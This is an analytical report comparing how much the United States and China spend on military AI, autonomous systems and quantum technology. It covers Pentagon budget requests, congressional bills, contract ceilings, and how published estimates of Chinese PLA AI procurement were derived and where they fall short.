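The figures in this table cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because they do not all measure the same thing. For example, the separate figure for autonomy fell by more than half between FY2020 and FY2021, probably because the Pentagon counted fewer kinds of drone rather than because it cut its programmes. The rise from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion also mostly reflects a change in what was measured. At a briefing in June 2025, Pentagon officials divided the $13.4 billion into $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for software to connect them. Aircraft, including some flown remotely by a pilot, therefore made up about 70 per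 cent of the total, and software about 9 per cent.

The column for money provided is nearly empty because Congress grants money by account and programme. An appropriation for a surveillance aircraft may pay for the recognition software on board, but lawmakers do not record how much of the money goes to the software. Funding can be traced from request to grant only for programmes with their own budget lines, such as the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon body that took over from Replicator in 2025. DAWG received $225.9 million in FY2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

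The reconciliation law of July 2025 is easier to search because its text gives purposes and amounts. It set aside $250 million for the "AI ecosystem", $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems, and $124 million for AI at the Pentagon's test ranges. It also provided $450 million for autonomy and AI in shipbuilding and $200 million for automating the Pentagon's financial audits. These amounts total about $1.4 billion, less than one per cent of the $153.3 billion that the law gave the Pentagon.

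The same law provided much more money for drones, with $2.1 billion for medium-sized uncrewed ships and $1.4 billion to expand the American small-drone industry. The $13.4 billion request for FY2026 probably includes some of this money.

### The $102.5 billion request

The largest figure cited comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which lists what the Pentagon wants Congress to fund through reconciliation. The Pentagon requests $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", or 29 per cent of the $350 billion package. This includes $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative, $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI computing, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and $0.5 billion for priority AI projects.

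The computing money would pay for an "AI Arsenal" of data centres and specialised chips. Pentagon offices now buy clusters of these chips separately, which the Pentagon considers wasteful. It wants a central core for training models and regional centres next to its commands around the world. Units in the field would get computers built into shipping containers. The government would own most of the system, but some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run. The intelligence agencies would also use the Arsenal, so not all of the $46.0 billion is strictly military spending.

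Most of the computing request is hard to find in the budget tables. The Pentagon put $29.5 billion of it in a procurement line called "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense). Another $4.2 billion in procurement money and $12.3 billion in operating money would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. The request does not state the number of data centres or chips, or any delivery dates, so Congress has little to check the price against.

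The details of the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence are classified. The Pentagon says publicly only that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities". The $0.5 billion for priority projects covers AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, factories and maintenance.

Drone Dominance sounds like a plan to buy drones, but less than a third of the money would do that.

| Part of Drone Dominance | Request | Share |
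|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software for systems to operate together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Training, staff and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

The defensive money would pay for interceptors, fixed defences and mobile teams to protect more than 250 sites. The logistics money would pay for leased storage sites and thousands of container platforms, which commercial carriers would move so that the drones did not depend on military transport. This spending may be essential in a war, since drones stored in California would be no use to Taiwan, but few people would count leasing warehouses as spending on AI.

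The $4.5 billion for what the Pentagon calls collaborative autonomy is the part that is most clearly AI. It would pay for control software, common interfaces and "intent-based tasking", in which an operator gives a group of machines a goal and the software assigns tasks to each machine. Some of the $16.9 billion for purchases would also buy recognition and navigation AI already installed on the drones, but the Pentagon does not list its cost separately. A strict count of AI spending within the whole $102.5 billion would include the computing, the classified programme, the priority projects and collaborative autonomy, which total $53.4 billion, or about half.

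The Pentagon describes both the drone money and the computing money as multi-year investments. If it spent both evenly over four years, roughly the period the 2025 law allowed, the total would be about $25 billion a year. Headlines that compare the full request with a single year's spending in FY2026 therefore exaggerate the growth, even if Congress approves all of it.

### Why the totals differ

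Reports put the drone request at either $53.6 billion or $54.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists a Pentagon request of $53.6 billion for DAWG through reconciliation and another $1.0 billion through the regular budget. The $54.6 billion figure is the total for DAWG, and the $53.6 billion figure is the cost of Drone Dominance.

DefenseScoop reported that DAWG's budget would grow by more than 24,000 per cent, from $225.9 million in FY2026 to $54.6 billion. The regular funding alone would still more than quadruple DAWG's budget.

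The same Congressional Research Service tables list $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, not $46.0 billion. They omit the $12.3 billion of operating money because they cover only procurement and research, and they also omit the smaller procurement line.

The total for drones and counter-drone weapons is unclear because the Department of War describes part of it in two conflicting ways. DefenseScoop reported more than $70 billion after Jules Hurst, then acting budget chief, told journalists about the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and "$21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technologies and advanced systems". In one passage of its budget overview, the department describes $20.6 billion for attack drones, counter-drone systems and large uncrewed aircraft as additional to Drone Dominance. In another, it gives the same $20.6 billion as the total for counter-drone defence, including $14.4 billion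 from Drone Dominance. The two sums add up to $74.2 billion if the first description is right, but if the second is right, adding them counts $14.4 billion twice and the total is $59.8 billion.

The choice of budget category also distorts the figures. The Pentagon requested all $53.6 billion as research money, in a category for prototypes, although it plans to spend $16.9 billion of it on equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed journalists alongside Hurst, defended this by saying that drones change within weeks, so the Pentagon would not be "buying one set baseline". He also said that research money does not typically buy a large lot of any one thing. That is a reasonable way to pay for experiments, but it seems inconsistent with Hegseth's promise of hundreds of thousands of attack drones. Classifying the money as research also means that DAWG would account for about 16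 per cent of the Pentagon's $343.7 billion research request, and that a comparison of American and Chinese military research spending would include the cost of leased warehouses.

None of these totals is complete, and none includes secret programmes. A proposed $1 billion investment fund elsewhere in the reconciliation request could buy stakes in AI hardware and quantum computing companies, and the shipbuilding section includes $50 million for an uncrewed vessel.

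### The request in Congress

All of the $102.5 billion depends on a reconciliation law. Republicans controlled both chambers when the Pentagon sent the request in April, and they had passed such a law the year before. But the members who write the regular defence bills, many of them Republicans, disliked the plan from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials that month that their priorities belonged in the regular budget or in a planned supplemental request for the costs of the war with Iran.

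In June the House Appropriations Committee called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Senate appropriators had similar doubts and thought another large defence bill of this kind unlikely (Novelly, 2026).

Appropriators have an interest here, because reconciliation moves decisions on defence money from their committees to the armed services committees, but they also have evidence. The Senate Appropriations Committee found that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 law's defence money almost a year after Congress passed it, a slower pace than with regular appropriations. The committee also pointed out that a stopgap law does not extend programmes funded by reconciliation. A drone programme that started with one-time money could therefore stop when that money ran out, even while the rest of the Pentagon kept spending at the previous year's rate.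 Hurst defended the plan by saying that the Pentagon wanted flexibility over when to commit the funds, but that does not answer this objection.

The midterm elections in November made a large package even less likely. Reconciliation helps a party that controls both chambers avoid bargaining with the other party. Three days after the vote, McDougall (2026) wrote in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. The presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was by then discussing a $1 trillion cap, which is less than the regular FY2027 bills alone would provide.

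Republicans could in theory still pass a bill before the new Congress meets in January. But Mike Rogers, the Republican who now chairs the same committee, said a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought that a smaller bill, if one was possible at all, would have to fill the gap that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Even the reduced sum of about $50 billion that Hegseth sought in October for drones would have to compete with the fuel, repair and missile costs of those operations.

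### What the bills contain

The House Appropriations Committee approved its regular defence bill in June by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, and did not take up the reconciliation package, MeriTalk reported. The bill provides $1,072 billion, the amount requested and $234 billion more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense*. Very little of that increase is for the new AI and drone initiatives. The committee gave DAWG the $1.0 billion in the regular request and gave the AI Arsenal nothing, because the Pentagon had requested no regular funding for it.

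The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA both include $1.0 billion for DAWG. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes to pass. The Senate version would withhold some of DAWG's money and some of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

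In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee instead moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, so that the money would no longer depend on a second law. Its summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion under drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work on defence against drones. The committee spread these funds across the services instead of concentrating them in one office. It added $500 million elsewhere in the bill for passive protection of bases against drones.

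If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1.0 billion already requested, DAWG's programmes would receive about $4 billion, roughly 18 times what DAWG had in FY2026 but about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. Most of the $69 billion is for other priorities, including about $41 billion for new missile and interceptor contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. With the $5 billion for drones and drone defence, these items total about $61 billion. That leaves at most $8 billion for everything else, so the bill can include only a small part, if any, of the $46.0 billion for AI computing.

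The regular budget also pays for AI and drones outside these new initiatives. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion for AI and command networks includes the $46.0 billion for computing, which leaves $12.5 billion. Of that remainder, $6.8 billion would put AI into existing equipment and office systems, $2.3 billion would pay for the Maven Smart System and a related network for directing fire, and $2.2 billion would go to research. The overview does not itemise the other $1.2 billion. The Pentagon's $54.0 billion for autonomous systems includes $39.2 billion from Drone Dominance, which leaves $14.8 billion.

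These remainders total $27.3 billion. The total falls to about $24 billion if the Pentagon also counted the classified programme and the priority projects under AI, since it wants to fund those through reconciliation too. If the committee funded all of these programmes as requested, the House bill would contain between $24 billion and $27 billion. The Senate's extra money for DAWG would raise the upper end to about $30 billion. The true amount could be lower because the committees cut some programmes and one piece of drone software may be counted under both headings.

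Without reconciliation funding, the $14.8 billion for autonomous systems is only about a tenth more than the $13.4 billion requested for FY2026, if the two headings cover the same things. The Senate's additional money would raise the increase to about a third. That would be large for any government programme, but far smaller than the transformation Hegseth has described.

None of this was law by late November, when the House and Senate still had to agree on one text.

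### Contracts with AI companies

Large figures also come from contracts, but the largest are usually ceilings. The Pentagon may order up to that amount but is not committed to spending it all.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes of AI tools for military and office work. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million. When OpenAI's agreement was announced, the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million, about one per cent of the maximum. Anthropic's ceiling is an even weaker guide to future payments, because the Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk.

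Contract ceilings can also rise if a product proves popular. Palantir's 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System allowed up to $480 million over five years. A year later the Pentagon raised the maximum by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion, because more commands wanted to use the software.

Contract values should not be added to budget figures, because that would count the same work twice. The Pentagon pays Palantir for Maven, for example, out of budget lines such as the $2.3 billion for Maven and the fire-direction network. A company's announcement of a new contract therefore does not mean that Congress has provided new money.

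Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That is about 60 times the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in FY2024, and more than the $102.5 billion it is seeking through reconciliation.

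## How much China spends on military AI

China publishes no figure for military AI spending, so any estimate has to start from its total defence budget. In March 2026 the government proposed a budget of 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), 7 per cent more than in 2025. It was the eleventh year in a row of single-digit growth and the smallest rise since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026). The budget grew by 7.2 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

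A budget that grows 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years. In its December 2025 report on China's military, excerpted in Small Wars Journal (2025), the Pentagon noted that the announced budget had nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader.

### Estimates of the true total

Most outside analysts think China spends much more on its military than it announces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that it spent $336 billion in 2025, 7.4 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation. The official 2025 budget was about $247 billion. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a $341 billion estimate from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The Pentagon's 2025 estimate was 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure, which would mean $325 billion to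 $402 billion for that year's budget. In 2002 the Pentagon thought the true total might be four times the official one, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

The estimates are higher mainly because the official budget omits some military spending. CSIS's list of omissions includes part of the research budget, parts of the space programme and the running costs of provincial bases. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, has a separate budget, which included about $25 billion from the central government in 2025. But the defence budget also covers some things that many countries pay for from other budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers. Analysts must decide which items to count and guess the cost of those for which China publishes no figures. For AI, the omitted research spending matters most, because much of the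 work on new software is still research.

Estimates of China's military spending also depend on how they account for prices. SIPRI converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, but soldiers' pay and many other costs are lower in China. In a 2024 study that CSIS cites, M. Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham adjusted for Chinese prices and estimated China's 2024 military spending at about $471 billion, 1.4 times the figure at market rates.

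For several recent years, China has given the United Nations the same rough breakdown of its defence budget as in its 2019 white paper, although news reports such as The Standard's *China boosts defence spending 7pc in drive to modernise by 2035* often state that it gives none. Equipment took 42.4 per cent in 2024, the highest share on record. If the share is the same in 2026, China will spend about $117 billion of its official budget on equipment, from rifles to aircraft carriers.

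### How researchers arrived at $1.6 billion

The best-known estimate of the AI share comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examined the PLA's purchases. Like other armed forces, the PLA publishes notices when it wants to buy something and when it awards a contract, and so do China's state-owned defence companies.

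The researchers collected 66,207 of these records, published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contracts for equipment, including software, and 18,354 of those were public and gave details such as the buyer and the supplier. The researchers searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public equipment contracts.

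To convert this share into dollars, Fedasiuk and colleagues took China's official 2021 budget of $209 billion and assumed that 41 per cent would go on equipment, as in 2017, the latest year for which they had a breakdown. That gave about $86 billion for equipment, 1.9 per cent of which is about $1.6 billion a year. They described this as a minimum, because their sample left out secret projects and most research.

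The estimate's weak point is that the researchers applied AI's share of the number of contracts, 1.9 per cent, to spending. An order for toilet seats and an order for a combat drone each counted as one contract. Suppose a navy signs 100 contracts, including two for AI software at $240,000 each and one for a $900 million destroyer. AI then makes up 2 per cent of the contracts but only about 0.05 per cent of the spending.

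The AI contracts in the sample were small. Only 205 of the 343 had a listed price, ranging from $1,300 for an "intelligent" alarm detector to $3 million for a system to manage drone data. The average was about $240,000 and the total about $49 million. (An endnote in the study also gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too high.) If the contracts without a listed price cost the same on average, all 343 would come to about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million over a year. That is less than a tenth of the $1.6 billion estimate. The rest comes from assuming that AI makes up the same share of the purchases the researchers could not see.

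That assumption could make the estimate too high, because warships, aircraft and missiles probably take up much of the $86 billion but few of the contracts. The estimate could also be too low if there are a few large secret AI projects. The $1.6 billion is therefore a rough guess at the scale of spending in 2020 rather than a floor.

### How the estimate moves when one assumption changes

The estimate is easy to recalculate from the study's own figures. Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

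| Assumption | Estimated spending per year |
|---|---|
| Original method | $1.6 billion |
| AI contracts are worth half as much as the average contract | $0.8 billion |
| Drones and other vehicles do not count as AI | $1.0 billion |
| The 2026 official budget replaces the 2021 budget | $2.1 billion |
| All 523 keyword matches count as AI | $2.5 billion |
| AI's share is 5 per cent, as in contracts from the PLA's service branches | $4.3 billion |

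The highest figure in the table is more than five times the lowest. The service branches, such as the navy and air force, awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. State-owned companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest, and some of those purchases were parts for products that the companies would later sell to the PLA. This is a reason to use the service branches' higher share. But the branches also buy warships and aircraft, so applying their share to all equipment spending worsens the problem of contract size.

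Leaving out vehicles, which accounted for 121 of the 343 contracts, is also reasonable because Fedasiuk and colleagues often could not tell whether an "intelligent" vehicle used machine learning or was piloted remotely. The same uncertainty affects American figures that count whole drones.

The study also cites earlier CSET work, which found that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The researchers then used $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion as the two ends of a range, but the lower figure is for buying equipment and the upper one is for research. A country could spend $2 billion on each, for a total of $4 billion, which is above the top of the range. The evidence for 2020 supports little more than the researchers' broader conclusion that China was spending in the low billions of dollars.

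The contracts predate the release of ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which made cheap drones a priority for armed forces everywhere. There appears to be no newer public dollar estimate of China's annual spending on military AI. The $2.1 billion in the table applies the 2020 AI share to the 2026 budget, so it is not a newer estimate.

### What the later contract studies counted

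CSET researchers have since studied larger sets of documents without trying to estimate a national total. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a much longer list of keywords than the 2021 study and had a language model judge each notice. When the two methods gave different results, a person read the notice and decided.

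Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a price. These contracts were worth a total of $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. Because some records from early 2023 were missing, the researchers compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent (the study reports 16 per cent). Their value rose 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. This suggests that the PLA was buying more AI, at least through public contracts.

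The researchers were mainly interested in who was selling it, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies' contracts had the highest average value, about $747,000. Among these companies, the electronics group CETC won the most contracts, with 90, compared with 92 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes. Nearly three quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but these averaged only $170,000.

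In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied what the PLA wanted rather than what it had bought. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years and focused on those for command, intelligence and cyber operations. The PLA asked for software to help commanders make decisions, to find American ships and submarines, and to create and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the requests had small budgets, and they found none for a major weapons system. They could not tell which requests had led to working products. The requests are no longer online, so the findings are hard for others to check.

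Both studies count documents, and neither measures how much China spends on military AI. The $535.5 million leaves out secret contracts and those without a published price. It may also include money that the PLA never paid, since an award notice does not show whether the supplier delivered. McFaul and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent everything the PLA buys. The two sets of documents cannot be combined either. The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not show that about a third of requests succeed, because one purchase can produce several notices before anyone wins a contract.

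Comparing the CSET studies over time is just as risky. The priced contracts came to about $6 million a month in 2020 and $22 million a month in 2023 and 2024. Some of that increase may be real, but the later study used a longer list of keywords and a definition of AI that covered data collection and specialised chips, so it would have found more contracts even if the PLA had bought exactly the same things.

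### Civilian firms, state investment and secrecy

Part of China's spending on military AI does not appear in defence accounts because civilian firms and local governments pay for it. China's leaders have long wanted the civilian and military sectors to work together. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy and put more emphasis on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Officials have used the term less often in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

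*We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, by one of the CSET researchers, reports that private companies that contribute to military modernisation receive research subsidies and tax breaks. An example with invented numbers shows how this support affects estimates of military spending. Suppose a company spends 100 million yuan developing recognition software. A province invests 60 million in the company, tax breaks are worth another 20 million, and the PLA buys the first copies for 10 million. An analyst who reads only the PLA's contracts will count 10 million yuan, while one who adds all the public support will count 90 million, even if the company sells most of its software to shops and factories.

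An engineer from the state aircraft industry founded the drone maker Tengden in 2016, and the company soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues classify Tengden as a non-traditional supplier because it does not report state ownership. The two regional governments' investments helped build this weapons maker, but a count of PLA contracts leaves those investments out.

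Civilian customers also pay for some of the development. The PLA has asked suppliers for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs, according to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Civilian buyers have already covered much of the cost of designing these commercial products. The United States benefits in the same way when the Pentagon buys language models that private investors paid to develop, so leaving out civilian money lowers the spending figures for both countries. Nobody has worked out which country's figures it lowers more.

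Like the missing civilian money, price differences could make the comparison understate China's military AI effort, since a given sum may buy more drones or more hours of programming there. If the 1.4 ratio for Chinese defence spending as a whole also applied to AI, the $1.6 billion of 2020 would have bought as much as $2.2 billion in the United States. But the ratio may not apply to AI, because it is an average that includes soldiers' pay, and a Chinese laboratory that needs advanced American chips pays no less for them.

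Secrecy is the hardest problem to correct for. About a quarter of the procurement records in the 2021 study were confidential or secret, including roughly one in eight of the contract awards. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the PLA's largest AI programmes were probably secret or missing from the records. A single hidden drone programme costing $500 million would nearly equal the value of all the priced contracts from 2023 and 2024 combined. Secret American programmes, by contrast, have to fit within published account totals.

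### Does China match, trail or outspend the United States?

The United States clearly spends more than China on its military as a whole. It spent $954 billion in 2025, 2.8 times as much as China by SIPRI's estimate, down from 3.2 times a year earlier. Even when adjusted for Chinese prices, China's spending is only about half that of the United States.

The claim that the two countries spend about the same on military AI comes from the 2021 study, which CSET's summary said put Chinese investment at "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The comparison used American figures for 2020 of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, and a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. About a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, so China's $1.6 billion is more comparable to the American total for both categories, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which is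 higher. Excluding vehicles leaves China with $1.0 billion, which is within the American range for AI alone. Spending is therefore similar only when vehicles are excluded, and only if the method behind the Chinese estimate is sound.

The South China Morning Post took the same study to mean that China, in the words of CSET's notice of the article, "could be investing more" than the United States. That was possible in 2020, since the Chinese figure was supposed to be a minimum and the American AI figure was small, but neither this study nor the two later ones contain evidence that it was true.

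Comparing contracts produces an equally unreliable result in America's favour. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Pentagon's 2026 AI contracts at $90.7 billion, about 170 times the $535.5 million in Chinese contracts from 2023 and 2024. But the American figure adds up the most the Pentagon could spend under each contract, while the Chinese figure covers only small public purchases.

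The best-supported claim is that China spends less than the United States on military AI, though this rests on the size of the two budgets and not on any measurement of Chinese AI spending. The regular US defence bills for FY2027 probably include $24 billion to $30 billion for AI and autonomous systems, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the total. If China devoted the same share of its official 2026 budget to them, it would spend roughly $6 billion to $8 billion. To reach even $24 billion, it would have to spend nearly 9 per cent of that budget, or about 6 per cent if AI were cheaper in China by the same ratio as defence in general. China could be spending that much in secret or through civilian budgets, but the procurement records show no sign of it.

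## How much the two countries spend on military quantum technology

The Pentagon spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on quantum technology, far less than it spends on AI and autonomous systems. Congress appropriated $781.2 million for quantum technology in FY2025, and the Pentagon requested $593.7 million for FY2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FY2026 request is about 4 per cent of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems that year, and less than 0.1 per cent of its total appropriation. China publishes no figure for military quantum spending, and the totals that journalists and analysts quote for the country include civilian research.

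The gap between quantum and AI spending depends partly on how the Pentagon counts AI. In FY2025, when it still reported AI separately from drones, it requested $1.8 billion for AI, and quantum received more than two-fifths as much. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum, AI And Space Anchor Pentagon’s Deep Tech Convergence Strategy* (2025) put AI and autonomy at just over $2.2 billion in the FY2026 research budget, less than four times the quantum request. Quantum spending is smaller by every count, but it is tiny by comparison only when the AI total includes whole aircraft and data centres.

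The $781.2 million is what Congress provided and the $593.7 million is what the Pentagon requested, so the drop does not prove that anyone cut the programme. But there is no sign of steady growth. Federal spending on quantum research, military and civilian together, more than doubled from $456 million in FY2019 to $1,041 million in FY2022. It then slipped to about $1,006 million in FY2024, and the White House requested $998 million for FY2025, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President’s FY 2025 Budget* (2024). The decline is steeper after adjusting for inflation.

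### The House plan to spend $567 million

In 2026 Bloomberg reported that the House was considering raising annual military quantum spending by 68 per cent, to $567 million, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Lawmakers Reportedly Pushing Higher Defense Spending on Quantum*. The baseline for that increase must be about $337 million, which is less than half of the FY2025 appropriation and $256 million below the FY2026 request. Spending $567 million would be a cut of 27 per cent from the FY2025 appropriation, or 4 per cent from the FY2026 request.

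Most of the difference may be money from the July 2025 reconciliation law, which reportedly set aside $250 million for the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, the Pentagon's main programme for testing quantum computers. The Pentagon counted much of that law's money in its FY2026 request. If it included the $250 million, its regular quantum request was about $344 million, close to the base of the House plan. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither figure comes with a list of the programmes it covers.

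Differences in what counts as quantum could also produce a gap this large. WISPRO's *Pentagon’s FY-26 budget reveals quantum tech linked to 61 different R&D programs* reports that 61 lines of the FY2026 research request mention quantum technology in their justifications. As with AI in drones, one analyst may count a whole navigation programme while another counts only its quantum sensor. A few dozen such choices could change the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

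The Pentagon does not appear to have published a quantum total for FY2027. The Congressional Research Service's quantum primer, updated in May 2026, a month after the budget request came out, still gives FY2026 as the latest year. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows proposed cuts in basic research from $2.40 billion to $2.14 billion and in applied research from $7.94 billion to $6.09 billion, counting reconciliation money in the FY2026 figures. Much quantum work belongs in these two categories, but the Pentagon could protect it while cutting other fields. Granted AI, a grant-writing company, reports that the President's budget would raise applied quantum funding at the defence and energy agencies, but the size of the increase can't be determined without a Pentagon total.

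None of the proposed increase is law. The stopgap that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and a draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would extend it to 19 March 2027. If Congress adopts the extension and does not pass a defence appropriation in the meantime, quantum programmes will receive funding at roughly last year's rate for almost half of the fiscal year.

### Civilian and intelligence money

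Civilian agencies pay for a large part of American quantum research. The Department of Energy requested $328 million for it in FY2026, $50 million more than the year before, according to the University of South Carolina. The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds university researchers, planned to spend $230 million on it in FY2024 and requested $231 million for FY2026.

| Amount | Year | What it covers |
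|---|---|---|
| $781.2 million | FY2025 | Pentagon, appropriated |
| $593.7 million | FY2026 | Pentagon, requested |
| About $337 million | Probably FY2026 | Pentagon, the base implied by the House plan |
| $567 million | FY2027 | Pentagon, House plan |
| $998 million | FY2025 | Research at civilian agencies and the Pentagon, requested |
| $328 million | FY2026 | Energy Department, requested |
| $231 million | FY2026 | National Science Foundation, requested |

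The $998 million federal total already includes the Pentagon, so adding the $781.2 million to it would count military funding twice. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. The Energy Department requested about $278 million for FY2025, and NSF's share was probably close to the previous year's $230 million. That leaves at most about $490 million for the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Homeland Security and the national standards laboratory combined. Either Congress gave the Pentagon far more than it requested, or the White House defines military quantum research more narrowly than the Congressional Research Service does.

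The largest recent commitment is civilian. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced plans to invest more than $2 billion of federal money directly in quantum companies. The Commerce Department intends to give $100 million each to PsiQuantum, which is trying to build a computer that uses particles of light as qubits, and to its competitor D-Wave. Bloomberg reported that some of the companies' political ties were attracting scrutiny. PsiQuantum's investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, and D-Wave went public in 2022 under Emil Michael, now the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The money does not come from the defence budget, but it will probably help the Pentagon too, which wants to use whatever machines these companies manage to build.

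It is harder to tell which totals include intelligence spending. The National Science and Technology Council names six agencies in its federal total, but not the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, or IARPA, the research agency for the intelligence services. Both fund quantum research. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so some of its spending may appear in the military figures. In June 2026 the NSA started a programme with the Army to help American companies build quantum computers. Ligon (2026), in *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*, quotes an NSA official who calls it "a significant expansion" of the agency's work in the field, but the announcement gives no spending figure.

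A single experiment can be hard to classify as military or civilian because it has so many backers. Researchers recently ran calculations on 48 "logical" qubits, each made from several physical ones so that the machine could correct errors. DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research), IARPA (its counterpart for the intelligence agencies), the National Science Foundation, the Army and private companies helped pay for the work.

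### Testing whether a useful quantum computer is possible

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative accounts for much of the military quantum spending whose purpose is public. It tests whether any company can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer, one whose results are worth more than it costs to run, by 2033, though DARPA does not predict that any will. Defense Daily's *DARPA Program Explores Possibility of Scaling Up Quantum Computers* reports that DARPA studied a similar question with Microsoft, Atom Computing and PsiQuantum in an earlier programme, so that an adversary's sudden progress would not catch the United States unprepared.

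Companies go through three stages. In Stage A, which lasts about six months, a company describes the computer it wants to build and tries to persuade DARPA's reviewers that the design is plausible. Those that succeed spend about a year in Stage B on a detailed development plan, which must show how they would handle the main technical risks. In Stage C, DARPA and independent experts check the company's hardware to see whether the full machine could be built as designed and would work as intended.

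Such tests matter because companies are asking for money long before they have anything useful to sell. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that many experimental machines have about 100 qubits or fewer, while simulating important chemical reactions will probably take more than 100,000. The Pentagon hopes to use such simulations to design better materials and weapons. Edward Parker, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told The Wire China (2025) that there was a decent chance that quantum technology would become as transformative as the internet, and also a decent chance that it would "completely fizzle out".

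In October 2026 the Pentagon announced about $350 million in quantum computing initiatives (Newsroom America, *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives*, 2026). About $200 million is new money for four companies entering Stage C, an average of about $50 million each. The other $150 million is a conditional loan commitment to PsiQuantum from the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies whose products the Pentagon considers important. PsiQuantum would use the loan for manufacturing and prototypes in the United States. Before the announcement, DARPA had already invested more than $650 million in companies that might one day supply quantum computers.

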